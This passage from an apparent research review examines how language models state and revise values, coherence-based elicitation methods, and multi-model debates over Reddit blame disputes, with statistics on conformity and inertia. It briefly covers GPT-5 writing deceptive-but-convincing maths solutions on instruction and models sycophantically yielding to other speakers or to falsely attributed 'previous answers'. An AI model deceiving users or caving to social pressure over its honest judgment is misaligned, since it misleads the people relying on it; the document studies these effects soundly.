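In a second analysis, Stroganov tested whether a model's final prompts resemble one another more than they resemble other models' prompts. He checked each prompt for 14 groups of value words and measured overlap as the number of groups two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for two prompts by different models. Chance would be very unlikely to produce this gap, but the gap is modest, and most of the overlap also occurs between different models. GPT-5.1's prompts were the most alike, at 0.77, and Sonnet's very short happiness prompts were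 the least alike, at 0.28.

To assess the models' values before the loop, Stroganov then asked each one three neutral questions about what it cares about, with no system prompt. For all five models still available, the final prompts were closer to the model's own answers than to the other models' answers. The margin ranged from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. The answers typically mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 groups, so the measure barely distinguishes the models, and the consistent direction across all five is better evidence than the size of the margins.

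The early appearance of the shared values, the resemblance within models and the match with earlier answers together suggest inherited bias. The models seem mostly to have written down leanings they already had, though that doesn't make the values bad. It is less clear where the leanings came from. Stroganov calls the models without a system prompt "base" models, but they are finished assistants, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and any hidden instructions from the provider. Companies may also have trained their models on much of the same text and with similar ideas of a good assistant, which would explain the shared values even if the models hadn't reflected at all.

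### Why a model might stop

When Opus stopped after one version in freedom mode, it wrote that it had tested 19 scenarios without finding a clear failure, and that "Recognizing when to stop is itself an important capability". That explanation could be accurate, but a model trained to be modest and concise might write the same thing whether or not the prompt needed more work. GPT-4o kept revising, which could equally be a trained habit of treating any request to improve something as a request for new text.

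Researchers could help distinguish judgment from habit by planting a fault in the starting prompt, such as an instruction to invent sources, and checking whether the model removes it before stopping. They should also vary the starting point. All 54 runs began with an empty prompt, so the experiment doesn't address Rawls's open question about different starting points. It can't show whether a model that began with a prompt putting loyalty above honesty would end up with the same instructions as one that began with the opposite priority.

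Each model had only three runs in each mode, so one different outcome changes a rate by 33 percentage points. Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs and GPT-4o in one of nine, a difference large enough to take seriously, but smaller patterns, such as GPT-5.1 stopping once in improvement mode, are not. Hidden provider instructions could account for some of the differences between models, and another set of tools might produce different stopping rates. Claude models did much of the classifying, and Claude helped write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias.

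Stating values in a prompt also doesn't mean that a model acts on them. The experiments with scenarios under pressure showed that some models act against their own stated moral judgments. The audit, this study's only measure of behaviour, compares how well answers serve a request, not whether they are honest. GPT-4o kept references to accuracy and transparency through more than a hundred versions of its prompt, but nobody has tested whether they made it more truthful.

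### Coherence as evidence of truth

A model's final outlook could be inherited and still fit together well. Qiu and colleagues argue that this kind of fit can be evidence of truth. They start with a list of questions and choose one answer to each. The coherence of the whole set, χ, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

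Each term measures how predictable an answer is, given the answers before it. In their example, one question is which sauce people put on burgers and the other is which they put on fries. Suppose 30 per cent of people use mayonnaise on both and nobody uses it on only one. The other 70 per cent divide equally among four combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise is then the least likely answer to each question, at 30 per cent against 35 for either alternative. Mayonnaise on both is still the most coherent set of answers, at 30 per cent against 17.5 for each other pair, but picking the most likely answer to each question separately would miss it.

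With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check. The model therefore picks a question, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. In the long run, this produces coherent sets of answers more often than incoherent ones, and lowering the temperature increases the difference.

Qiu and colleagues present debate as the same search with only two questions, why a claim is right and why it is wrong. Each side redraws its argument in light of the other's, and the pair should tend towards arguments that anticipate each other. This works if the sides take turns, but in the version they write out, both sides reply at once to the other's previous argument, and the result doesn't follow. Suppose the sauce example starts with mayonnaise on the burger and ketchup on the fries. The burger answer changes to ketchup to match the fries, while the fries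 answer changes to mayonnaise to match the burger, so the two swap sauces every round and never match. Pairing each argument with the reply it receives would repair the proof, but the claim that debate maximises coherence needs more care for debates in which everyone answers simultaneously.

The link from coherence to truth comes from learning theory. Highly coherent sets of answers have short descriptions, and there are few of them, so one is unlikely to match a list of correct answers by luck. Suppose someone has checked N answers chosen at random. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the checked ones by at most

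√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 checked answers and δ = 0.05, a set with a coherence of −50 has an overall accuracy within 23 percentage points of its checked accuracy. For a set with a coherence of −500, the margin is 71 points. Higher coherence reduces the margin for a given number of checked answers, but the margin still depends on that number, N.

The methods that Qiu and colleagues want to explain use no checked answers when they run. They argue that pretraining has already supplied the information, a conjecture they support with a heuristic argument. They prove a narrower claim, that among methods that favour short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model that most closely approximates the process producing the correct answers. They acknowledge that the method with the best guarantee may not produce the best results in practice. They also assume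 that the model finds the true set of answers more coherent than a typical set. If it doesn't, the search may settle on answers that are "coherent-but-false".

### Tests on problems with known answers

In one test, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related mathematics problems, either honestly or under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then judged the solutions. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it rated them one at a time, but the honest solutions in a group made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on instruction, so this measure of mutual predictability might not catch errors that arise naturally.

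In another test, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly resampled its answers to 100 school mathematics problems. Its average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent over 40 rounds, although the peaks of individual runs, reached about halfway through, averaged 46 per cent. On problems outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Too much searching can do harm. In early trials, some runs collapsed until the researchers mixed in samples from the model's original state.

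Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had already obtained stronger results with a related method. Their program labels statements true or false, searching for a set of labels in which each is predictable from all the others and no two contradict each other. A model fine-tuned on these labels judged answers to questions about common misconceptions with 90.9 per cent accuracy, against 92.0 per cent for one trained on the correct labels. The search starts from a few random labels, and when the researchers made them all wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. On factual questions, then, the outcome depended much more on the model than on the starting labels.

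### Moral questions have no answer key

Wen and colleagues also tested their method on judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. It reached 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.5 per cent for training on human labels. But the "correct" answer was the majority vote of four people. The result shows that coherence can recover a widely shared opinion that the model had already learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show whether that opinion is right. When the researchers counted poems that mentioned the sun as better, without telling the model, the method did no better than chance. A moral view that is rare in the training text might be just as hard to recover, even if there are good reasons for it.

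A search for coherence may also produce something other than what the researchers asked for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several related methods could identify the factually correct statements in a political collection. Nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. A second test mixed solutions to maths problems with claims about what politics ought to be like, which have no answer key. Ideally, a method would assign high confidence to its maths answers and low confidence to its political ones, but every label-free method assigned about the same confidence to both. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and they didn't test Wen and colleagues' method itself, only one that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

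Qiu and colleagues expect coherence to help with moral questions too. They suggest that people came to see slavery as wrong because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. That is a fair example of moral progress, but coherence alone doesn't decide which belief should give way. A defender of slavery could have restored consistency by denying that rights are universal, and many did. In a model, the pretrained probabilities would determine which belief gives way, and today's models are trained on a great deal of text by people who condemn slavery. A model trained only on text from before abolition would make a better test. If the search moved that model's answers towards abolition, coherence would have contributed to moral progress, whereas a tidier defence of slavery would only be a more consistent version of an inherited bias.

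The choice of model also matters because fine-tuning may weaken the link between coherence and quality. Qiu and colleagues found this in larger models when they compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned on human preferences. They measured quality by the popularity rankings of eight models, so the evidence is thin, but it is relevant here because experiments on moral deliberation mostly use fine-tuned assistants. They also suggest using a model with good values to steer the search towards good values, which assumes that someone has already decided which values are good.

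Coherence can also reduce variety. In another experiment by Qiu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku redrew its answers to twelve science questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the set-up where this effect was clearest. A similar search over moral questions might merge views that ought to stay distinct.

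Models' values may also be less coherent than their self-written prompts suggest. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that if a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should still do so when A has more of whatever made it attractive. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. The standard GPT-5.4 model passed the test in only 41 per cent of these series, meaning that it never chose the outcome less often as the outcome improved. The figure rose to 59 per cent with reasoning switched on, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 74 per cent. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, but the results suggest that time to reason makes a model's preferences more coherent, and that a bigger model doesn't necessarily have more coherent ones.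 Ajayi and colleagues treat reasonable values as a separate condition for trusting an agent, because one with perfectly coherent preferences could still prefer terrible outcomes.

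## Models debating who is to blame in everyday disputes

When two models debate, they may again agree because of conformity. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate the same disputes either by answering simultaneously or by taking turns. This difference alone strongly affected which model gave way.

### The disputes and the rules

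The disputes come from the same Reddit forum as those in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of single models. The researchers started with 3,272 posts from early 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not been trained on them, and kept the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. Each model had to choose one of the forum's five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or there isn't enough information to say.

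The main experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their system prompt made finding the correct verdict the top priority. The models could change their verdicts, but not just to reach agreement. Each response gave a verdict first, then an explanation of at most two paragraphs. A debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds if they didn't.

In simultaneous debates, each model answered the first round without seeing the other's response. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again. In sequential debates, the second model read the first one's verdict and explanation before giving its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so the totals are more reliable than the result for any single dispute.

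### Answering at the same time

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreement expected from overall leanings | Never agreed | Changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 47% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 45% | 17.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 36% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

Most debates ended in the first round because the models agreed before any discussion. Much of this agreement could arise by chance from how often each model gave each verdict. GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in 79 to 85 per cent of cases, and Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. The expected figures in the table show how often each pair would agree if the models kept these overall proportions but ignored the details of each case. GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed only about eight percentage points more often than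 expected.

When GPT-4.1 and another model disagreed at first but later agreed, the other model had usually changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement after an initial disagreement in 290 debates, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six, so Gemini must have changed its verdict in at least 284. Against Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 31 debates, while 245 ended in agreement after an initial disagreement. The final verdicts in both pairings were therefore close to GPT-4.1's initial ones. When one party to a debate rarely changes its verdict, the consensus reflects that party's leanings, whether or not its reasons were better.

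The ranking of the models is clear, but their exact revision rates are less so. Gemini's rate of 41.2 per cent implies about 412 debates with a change, at least 122 of which must have ended without agreement. This contradicts Sachdeva and van Nuenen's suggestion elsewhere that the main models seldom changed their verdicts when debates ended that way.

Telling Gemini that it was in a debate seems to have changed as many of its verdicts as the debate itself did. When it judged the same disputes alone, with a prompt that didn't mention a debate, it blamed the other party about 27 per cent of the time. In the first round of simultaneous debate, before it had seen another model's answer, it did so 51 to 52 per cent of the time. Its first-round verdict matched its solo verdict in only about 54 per cent of disputes, compared with about 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 71 to 78 per cent for Claude.

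Some later changes might also have happened without the other model. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, by Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o changed 37 per cent of its answers to disputed factual questions when it reconsidered them without seeing any other answers. The Reddit experiment did not include a control in which models reconsidered alone.

### Answering in turn

When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round in nearly 90 per cent of debates, compared with 66 per cent when they answered simultaneously. Gemini also agreed in the first round about 90 per cent of the time when it answered second, whichever model went first.

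Claude didn't follow GPT-4.1 in the same way. When GPT-4.1 answered first and Claude second, only about 40 per cent of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66 per cent when they answered simultaneously. Claude therefore seems to have disagreed more often after reading GPT-4.1's case, though it isn't clear why.

When all three models took turns, they reached consensus on almost every dispute, but the verdict could depend on the order in which they spoke. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the models blamed the other party in more than 70 per cent of disputes. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The posts and the models were the same in both orders, so the consensus can't simply reflect the facts of each case.

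### Inertia and conformity in numbers

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarised these patterns with a statistical model of each choice. It gives every possible verdict v a score made up of five parts:

score(v) = θ_mv + φ_dv + α_m · own(v) + γ_prev,m · earlier(v) + γ_within,m · now(v).

The parameter θ_mv is model m's general leaning towards verdict v, and φ_dv is how strongly dispute d favours v, which is the same for all models. The term own(v) is 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient α_m measures inertia. The last two terms count how often the verdict has come up in earlier rounds and how often other models have already given it in the current round. Their coefficients measure conformity. A verdict's probability is proportional to e^score(v).

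Adding to a verdict's score multiplies its odds, which are the chance that the model chooses that verdict divided by the chance that the model doesn't. The table gives the estimated multipliers.

| Model | Its own verdict in the last round | Each time the verdict came up in earlier rounds | Each time another model has given it in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
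| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 would choose a verdict 20 per cent of the time when answering first, the odds of that verdict are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the previous speaker has just given that verdict, the odds are multiplied by 9.2 to reach 2.3, a probability of about 70 per cent. From the same 20 per cent, the probability would rise to 57 per cent for Gemini and only 20.5 per cent for Claude.

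The estimates also show how GPT-4.1 can be both the most inertial model and the most conforming. In the first round of a sequential debate, it has no earlier verdict to repeat, so inertia has no effect. If the two models have disagreed once, and GPT-4.1 would otherwise be equally likely to give either verdict, the next round depends on the format. In a simultaneous debate, its own verdict has a multiplier of 8.31 and the other model's has 1.30, so it keeps its own about 86 per cent of the time. In a sequential debate, the other model has just repeated its verdict, which raises that verdict's multiplier to 1.30 × 9.20, or about 12, and GPT-4.1 switches about 59 per cent of the time.

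These numbers depend somewhat on the statistical model. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed each debate its own tendency towards certain verdicts, GPT-4.1's multiplier for following the previous speaker fell from about 9 to about 6, which would raise the 20 per cent in the example to 61 per cent. A version in which inertia and conformity could reinforce each other fitted the data better than the one they chose to present, even after penalising its extra parameters. GPT-4.1 still had the most inertia and the most conformity to the previous speaker in both versions.

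The word "conformity" is a larger problem, because the coefficient combines the effects of the previous speaker's verdict and argument. The estimate would be just as high if Claude's arguments had persuaded GPT-4.1. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing some models only the verdict.

The disadvantage of speaking late is easier to measure in factual debates. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model in sequential debates on multiple-choice questions, using ten combinations of models. The stronger model had less influence on the final answer when it spoke last than when it spoke first, and the group was less accurate. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy. In a moral dispute, nobody knows in advance which model is more likely to be right, so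 making the last speaker less agreeable might change the group's verdict without improving it.

### Shared values or matching explanations

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked whether models that agreed on a verdict agreed on the values behind it. They narrowed a catalogue of values drawn from conversations with Claude down to 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication and child welfare. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each explanation with up to five of them. Overlap is again the number of values two explanations share divided by the number of different values found in either, so two sets of five with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

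| Pair | Average overlap when verdicts agreed | Late agreement: first round | Late agreement: last round | No agreement: first round | No agreement: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Overlap rose by 30 to 60 per cent in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, and by 6 to 17 per cent in those that never reached consensus. GPT-4.1 appealed to autonomy and personal boundaries more often than the other models did, and Claude and Gemini often took up these values after changing their verdicts. When GPT-4.1 changed its verdict against Claude, it most often took up empathy.

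The greater overlap in the values the models cited after late agreement could reflect either persuasion, with one model coming to recognise the values the other emphasised, or rationalisation. A model that switches to blaming the other party has to justify its new verdict, and some values naturally support that verdict. The overlap rose only to about the average for all rounds in which the models agreed, including those where they had agreed from the start without discussion. The response format also makes rationalisation more likely. The models wrote each verdict before its explanation, so that explanation can't have produced the verdict, although one from an earlier round could have influenced it.

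In another test with a similar result, Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding. GPT-4.1 then invoked this value in nearly half its messages, up from about a quarter, and the other two models also invoked it more. But the number of rounds and the rate of revision hardly changed. The values in an explanation can evidently change a good deal without much effect on how the debate goes.

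The measure is noisy. When a researcher labelled 100 of the same explanations, their labels overlapped with Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.53, and the labels from two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped by only 0.64. When two models agree on a verdict, the labels for their explanations therefore overlap nearly as much as the labels two readers give the same explanation.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at when a model changes its answer. Three copies of a small open model debated 2,400 questions. A third were about values, such as whether a school should separate pupils by ability if this raised average results but widened the gap between the top and the bottom. When a copy changed its answer, the researchers returned to the point where it had read the other copies' messages but hadn't yet written anything, and made it answer immediately. Depending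 on the model, it already gave its eventual answer in 48 to 65 per cent of these cases. When copies changed their answers without having seen any messages, the figure was 13 to 35 per cent.

The reasoning that a model writes after switching is therefore often not what made it switch. This doesn't rule out persuasion, because a person can also be convinced while reading an argument and only afterwards put the reasons into words. In a separate test, Batra and colleagues edited the messages that models received. On questions about values, explanations without the final answer accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of the combined effect and bare answers for the rest, which is evidence against pure copying. Still, an argument for a verdict usually makes the verdict obvious, so part of the effect credited to reasoning may be conformity.

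### Changing the goal

Removing the prompt's section on goals did not affect how often models changed their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen then tried two replacements in simultaneous debates. One made agreement as important as correctness, and the other told each model to prioritise convincing its opponent. The table shows how many debates ended without agreement.

| Pair | Correctness first | Agreement equally important | Convince the opponent |
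|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

When the prompt said agreement mattered as much as correctness, every model changed its verdict more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose most but remained the lowest. By Sachdeva and van Nuenen's figures, consensus became more common for two of the three pairs, and failures between GPT-4.1 and Gemini fell by more than half, although they say that consensus didn't become more common. So the instruction accounts for some of the consensus, even though the original prompt had warned against agreeing for its own sake.

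### Open-weight models

The researchers repeated the debates with open-weight models. In simultaneous debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 resembled GPT-4.1: it seldom changed its verdict, and it blamed the other party in 91 per cent of disputes. But in sequential debates it tended to move away from the previous speaker's verdict. Its estimated coefficient implies that if it would otherwise choose a verdict 20 per cent of the time, it would choose it only about 11 per cent of the time after another model had given it. A model's reluctance to change its verdict in one format therefore doesn't predict how it will behave in the other.

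The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model changed its verdict more often than any other model but still failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 per cent of debates. The 70-billion-parameter version failed in only 8 to 15 per cent. The smaller model sometimes switched verdicts and still disagreed with its opponent, so frequent revision isn't necessarily a sign of openness to argument.

### Which personas persuade

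*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave copies of one model different personas, whereas the Reddit debates used different models to get different opinions. The 500 personas combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used these personas to judge 131 relationship disputes on a scale from 1, where the narrator is to blame, to 5, where the others are. Human ratings of each dispute averaged a neutral 3. Pairs of personas that disagreed then took turns arguing for up to five rounds.

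Political ideology and personality had the largest effects on the opening judgments. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most, and libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least. Three of the four models leaned towards blaming the narrator whatever the persona, while Qwen3 more often blamed the other people in the dispute. So not all models share GPT-4.1's strong tendency to excuse narrators in the Reddit debates, even when judging posts from the same forum.

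Libertarian personas reached consensus most often, while authoritarian ones took longer and reached it less often. Liu and colleagues also measured how often a persona's opening view became the consensus. Personas that reached consensus most readily tended to give way, while those low in openness or agreeableness reached it less often but were more likely to prevail when they did. Libertarian-right personas scored high on both measures. But a model that rarely gives way after being told to be disagreeable is partly just following its prompt, so these results may reflect how models portray such people more than which arguments work.

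As the debates went on, the models gave higher probability to the ratings they chose, whether or not they had changed their ratings. Another model scored the logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals in their arguments, and all three scores tended to fall as confidence rose. Liu and colleagues see this as a move towards more tempered argument. The falling scores are also a reason to doubt that better arguments made the models more confident.

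Liu and colleagues found no significant effect when they reversed the speaking order. This doesn't conflict with the results for GPT-4.1, because Liu's personas all gave a judgment before the debate started, whereas the second speaker in a sequential Reddit debate did not. Liu and colleagues also tested whether order affected confidence and the rate of consensus, which could both stay the same even if the first speaker's view won more often.

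Personas can thus give copies of one model different starting views, but the copies may not argue as a varied group of people would. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite research that found groups of models converge more strongly than human groups do.

### How the wording changes the verdict

Every debate starts from a written account of the dispute, and the wording of that account can change the verdict. In one post from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of models judging alone, a man describes questioning his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine has often made her severely anxious. Three of four models said nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", although the actions he described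 had not changed.

This example is more dramatic than average. Adding a cue meant to influence the verdict, such as the narrator defending himself or saying that friends agreed with him, changed 11 per cent of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as mentioning the weather, changed 7.5 per cent, about the same as when the models judged the same text again. Self-defence tended to backfire, as it did for the man with the tea.

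The edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe as changes in point of view had a much larger effect, but the label is partly misleading. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27 per cent of verdicts. The other version kept the first person and only removed the forum's jargon, so that the narrator asked "Am I at fault?", but it still flipped 21 per cent. The researchers also adapted the judging instructions to each version. Much of the effect may therefore come from dropping the forum's format rather than from changing who tells the story.

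Liu and colleagues varied the judge's point of view. With 100 of their personas, GPT-4o's average blame score was 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the opponent. A higher score means more blame for the others.

Verdicts that blamed both parties or neither were the least stable in the single-model study. About half of them changed under the edits, compared with 9 per cent of verdicts against the other party. When the researchers removed the instruction to give a verdict and showed the models only the post, the share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38 to 9 per cent. Many models offered sympathy and practical advice instead. Requiring models to choose one of five verdicts may therefore create some of the disagreements that are then resolved through debate.

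### Newer models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that the models in their debates over Reddit disputes are already out of date, because newer ones reason at length before answering. Nobody appears to have repeated the debates with the reasoning models of 2026.

Evidence from older reasoning models suggests that the problem won't disappear on its own. In the single-model study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Changing the request's format flipped 19 per cent of their verdicts, only slightly fewer than the 22 to 28 per cent for ordinary models. The reasoning models rechecked their conclusions mostly on disputes where their verdicts were unstable. When they rechecked under all three formats, their verdicts matched across formats 38 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when they rechecked under none. Hard cases probably cause both the rechecking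 and the instability.

The closest follow-up on newer models is *Beyond Sycophancy*, by Wang and Koch (2026), which used 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. In an experiment relevant to inertia, they told a model that it had previously given an answer other than the one it preferred. GPT-4o, from 2024, came to favour the false answer over its real preference about 90 per cent of the time, but 17 per cent of the time when they attributed the same answer to another AI. When the false answer was presented as their own, GPT-5.4 came to favour it 12 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19 per cent of the time. The word "your" in "your previous answer" accounted for most of the effect.

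Batra and colleagues found something similar when they swapped the labels on two responses, so that a model saw another copy's text as its own previous opinion. The new label multiplied the odds that the model would choose that text's answer over the alternative by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference. A model that seems to be standing by a considered judgment may therefore be partly responding to a label, though Wang and Koch's results suggest that this is less of a problem in recent models.

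Wang and Koch also tested group pressure. A model gave its opinion, read arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions, and answered again. The two weakest models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, became less confident in their first answer with each additional copy that disagreed. Five stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, kept their first answer when two of the three copies disagreed. Three of the five were more confident when one copy agreed and two disagreed than when all three agreed. When all three disagreed, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max lost confidence. In that condition, the stronger models gave their first answer a probability below one half in 42 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5.

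Newer models may therefore be less likely than GPT-4.1 to follow a previous speaker, but the experiment can't establish this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 also kept their answers against a majority, so this resistance isn't new. Every model had committed to an answer before reading the others, and GPT-4.1 also rarely changed its answer under that condition. Wang and Koch took these models' judgments from the probabilities of the answer's first token, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond after reasoning at length.

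## How much agreement arises without better arguments

When models debated who was to blame, researchers could count how often one yielded, but not how often it was right to do so. The same kind of debate on questions with known answers, such as school mathematics or medical exam questions, serves as a control, because an answer key shows whether the group becomes more accurate as it comes to agree. If it doesn't, agreement in a moral debate is poor evidence of a better verdict, unless moral arguments affect models in some way that factual ones don't.

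### A model in which agents only count

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) represent each agent, a copy of a model, by a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The chance that an agent gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of the agent's weights. After each round, the agent reads all the answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. As the sum grows, each new round changes the agent's chances of giving each answer less.

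Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, S the total of its weights and n the number of answers it reads. Its weight for the right answer is then pS. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of p, about np of their answers should be right, so its expected belief after the round is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

Choi and colleagues proved that belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any one debate but doesn't change on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

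The theorem requires the agent's own belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents who start with the same weights and read every answer always meet this condition, but agents who read only their neighbours' answers may not. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group's average belief for agents with different starting beliefs. It holds if all agents have the same total weight and read every answer.

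Suppose five agents choose between A, which is right, and B. One agent weighs A against B at 4:1, another at 2:3, and the other three at 3:2. Their beliefs in A are therefore 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and the group's average is 0.6, so most likely three agents answer A and two answer B. Every agent then adds three to its weight for A and two to its weight for B. The first agent is now at 7:3 and the second at 5:5, so their beliefs in A are 0.7 and 0.5. The gap between them has halved but the group's average is still 0.6, so the agents agree more without being more accurate.

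The gap would have halved however the answers split, because both agents add the same numbers. The two beliefs would have been 0.8 and 0.6 with four answers for A, and 0.6 and 0.4 with two. The agents' beliefs therefore converge in this model whichever answer is right. Choi and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The mix of colours eventually stabilises, at proportions that depend heavily on the first few draws.

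If all five agents start at 3:2 in favour of the right answer and vote without debating, each is right 60 per cent of the time, but the majority is right 68 per cent of the time because separate errors partly cancel out. One round of debate before the vote raises the chance that they all give the same answer from 9 to 12 per cent. Each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but the majority's accuracy falls to 67 per cent because the agents are more likely to make the same mistake.

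The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it doesn't show that arguments are useless. It describes what debate would look like if reasons made no difference. *When Debate Helps* (2026) therefore treats the result as a null hypothesis to test, and finds that debate kept a lead over voting with one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

### Debate against a simple vote

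Choi and colleagues compared debates among five copies of a small model with a vote on the copies' first answers. The seven question sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two sets) and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| Model | One copy alone | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 3 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
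|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

The vote without debate did best for both models, but for Qwen its whole lead came from the two mathematical sets. In arithmetic, the vote was right 99 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent after five rounds of debate. On the other five sets, two rounds of debate beat the vote by about one point on average for Qwen, while the vote was ahead by about one point for Llama. Debate therefore had little effect on most subjects but greatly reduced accuracy in arithmetic. The set closest to moral judgment was the choice between chatbot replies, where the "right" answer is a human rater's preference. Every method scored between 44 and 54 per cent there, about the same as guessing.

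To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average copy's accuracy from round to round. It mostly stayed flat, though Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49 to 40 per cent. The series starts at round 1, when Qwen's copies got 54 per cent of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 81 per cent for a single copy working alone. If round 1 is the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, accuracy had already dropped before the series began, so the flat results support the theorem less than they seem to. In a more direct test, the researchers reran the next round of formal logic debates five times from the same point. Average accuracy stayed within about two points of its previous level.

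Scoring also explains part of the disagreement with earlier studies in which debate did better. When Choi and colleagues extracted final answers with an earlier study's method, debate scored 75 per cent on school mathematics and voting scored 67 per cent. When they told the copies to write their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94 per cent and debate 89 per cent.

Copies of a model often reach the right answer in these debates and then abandon it. When the researchers froze each copy's answer as soon as it was right, which requires an answer key, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 83 per cent, well above that of the vote.

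### How debate could improve answers

Two papers from January 2026 add something to the counting model that favours right answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a private critique, in which an agent assesses the arguments it has read and puts extra weight on the answers it finds convincing. If the critique has a total weight of m and each answer read counts once, the agent's expected belief becomes

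p + δ / (S + m + n),

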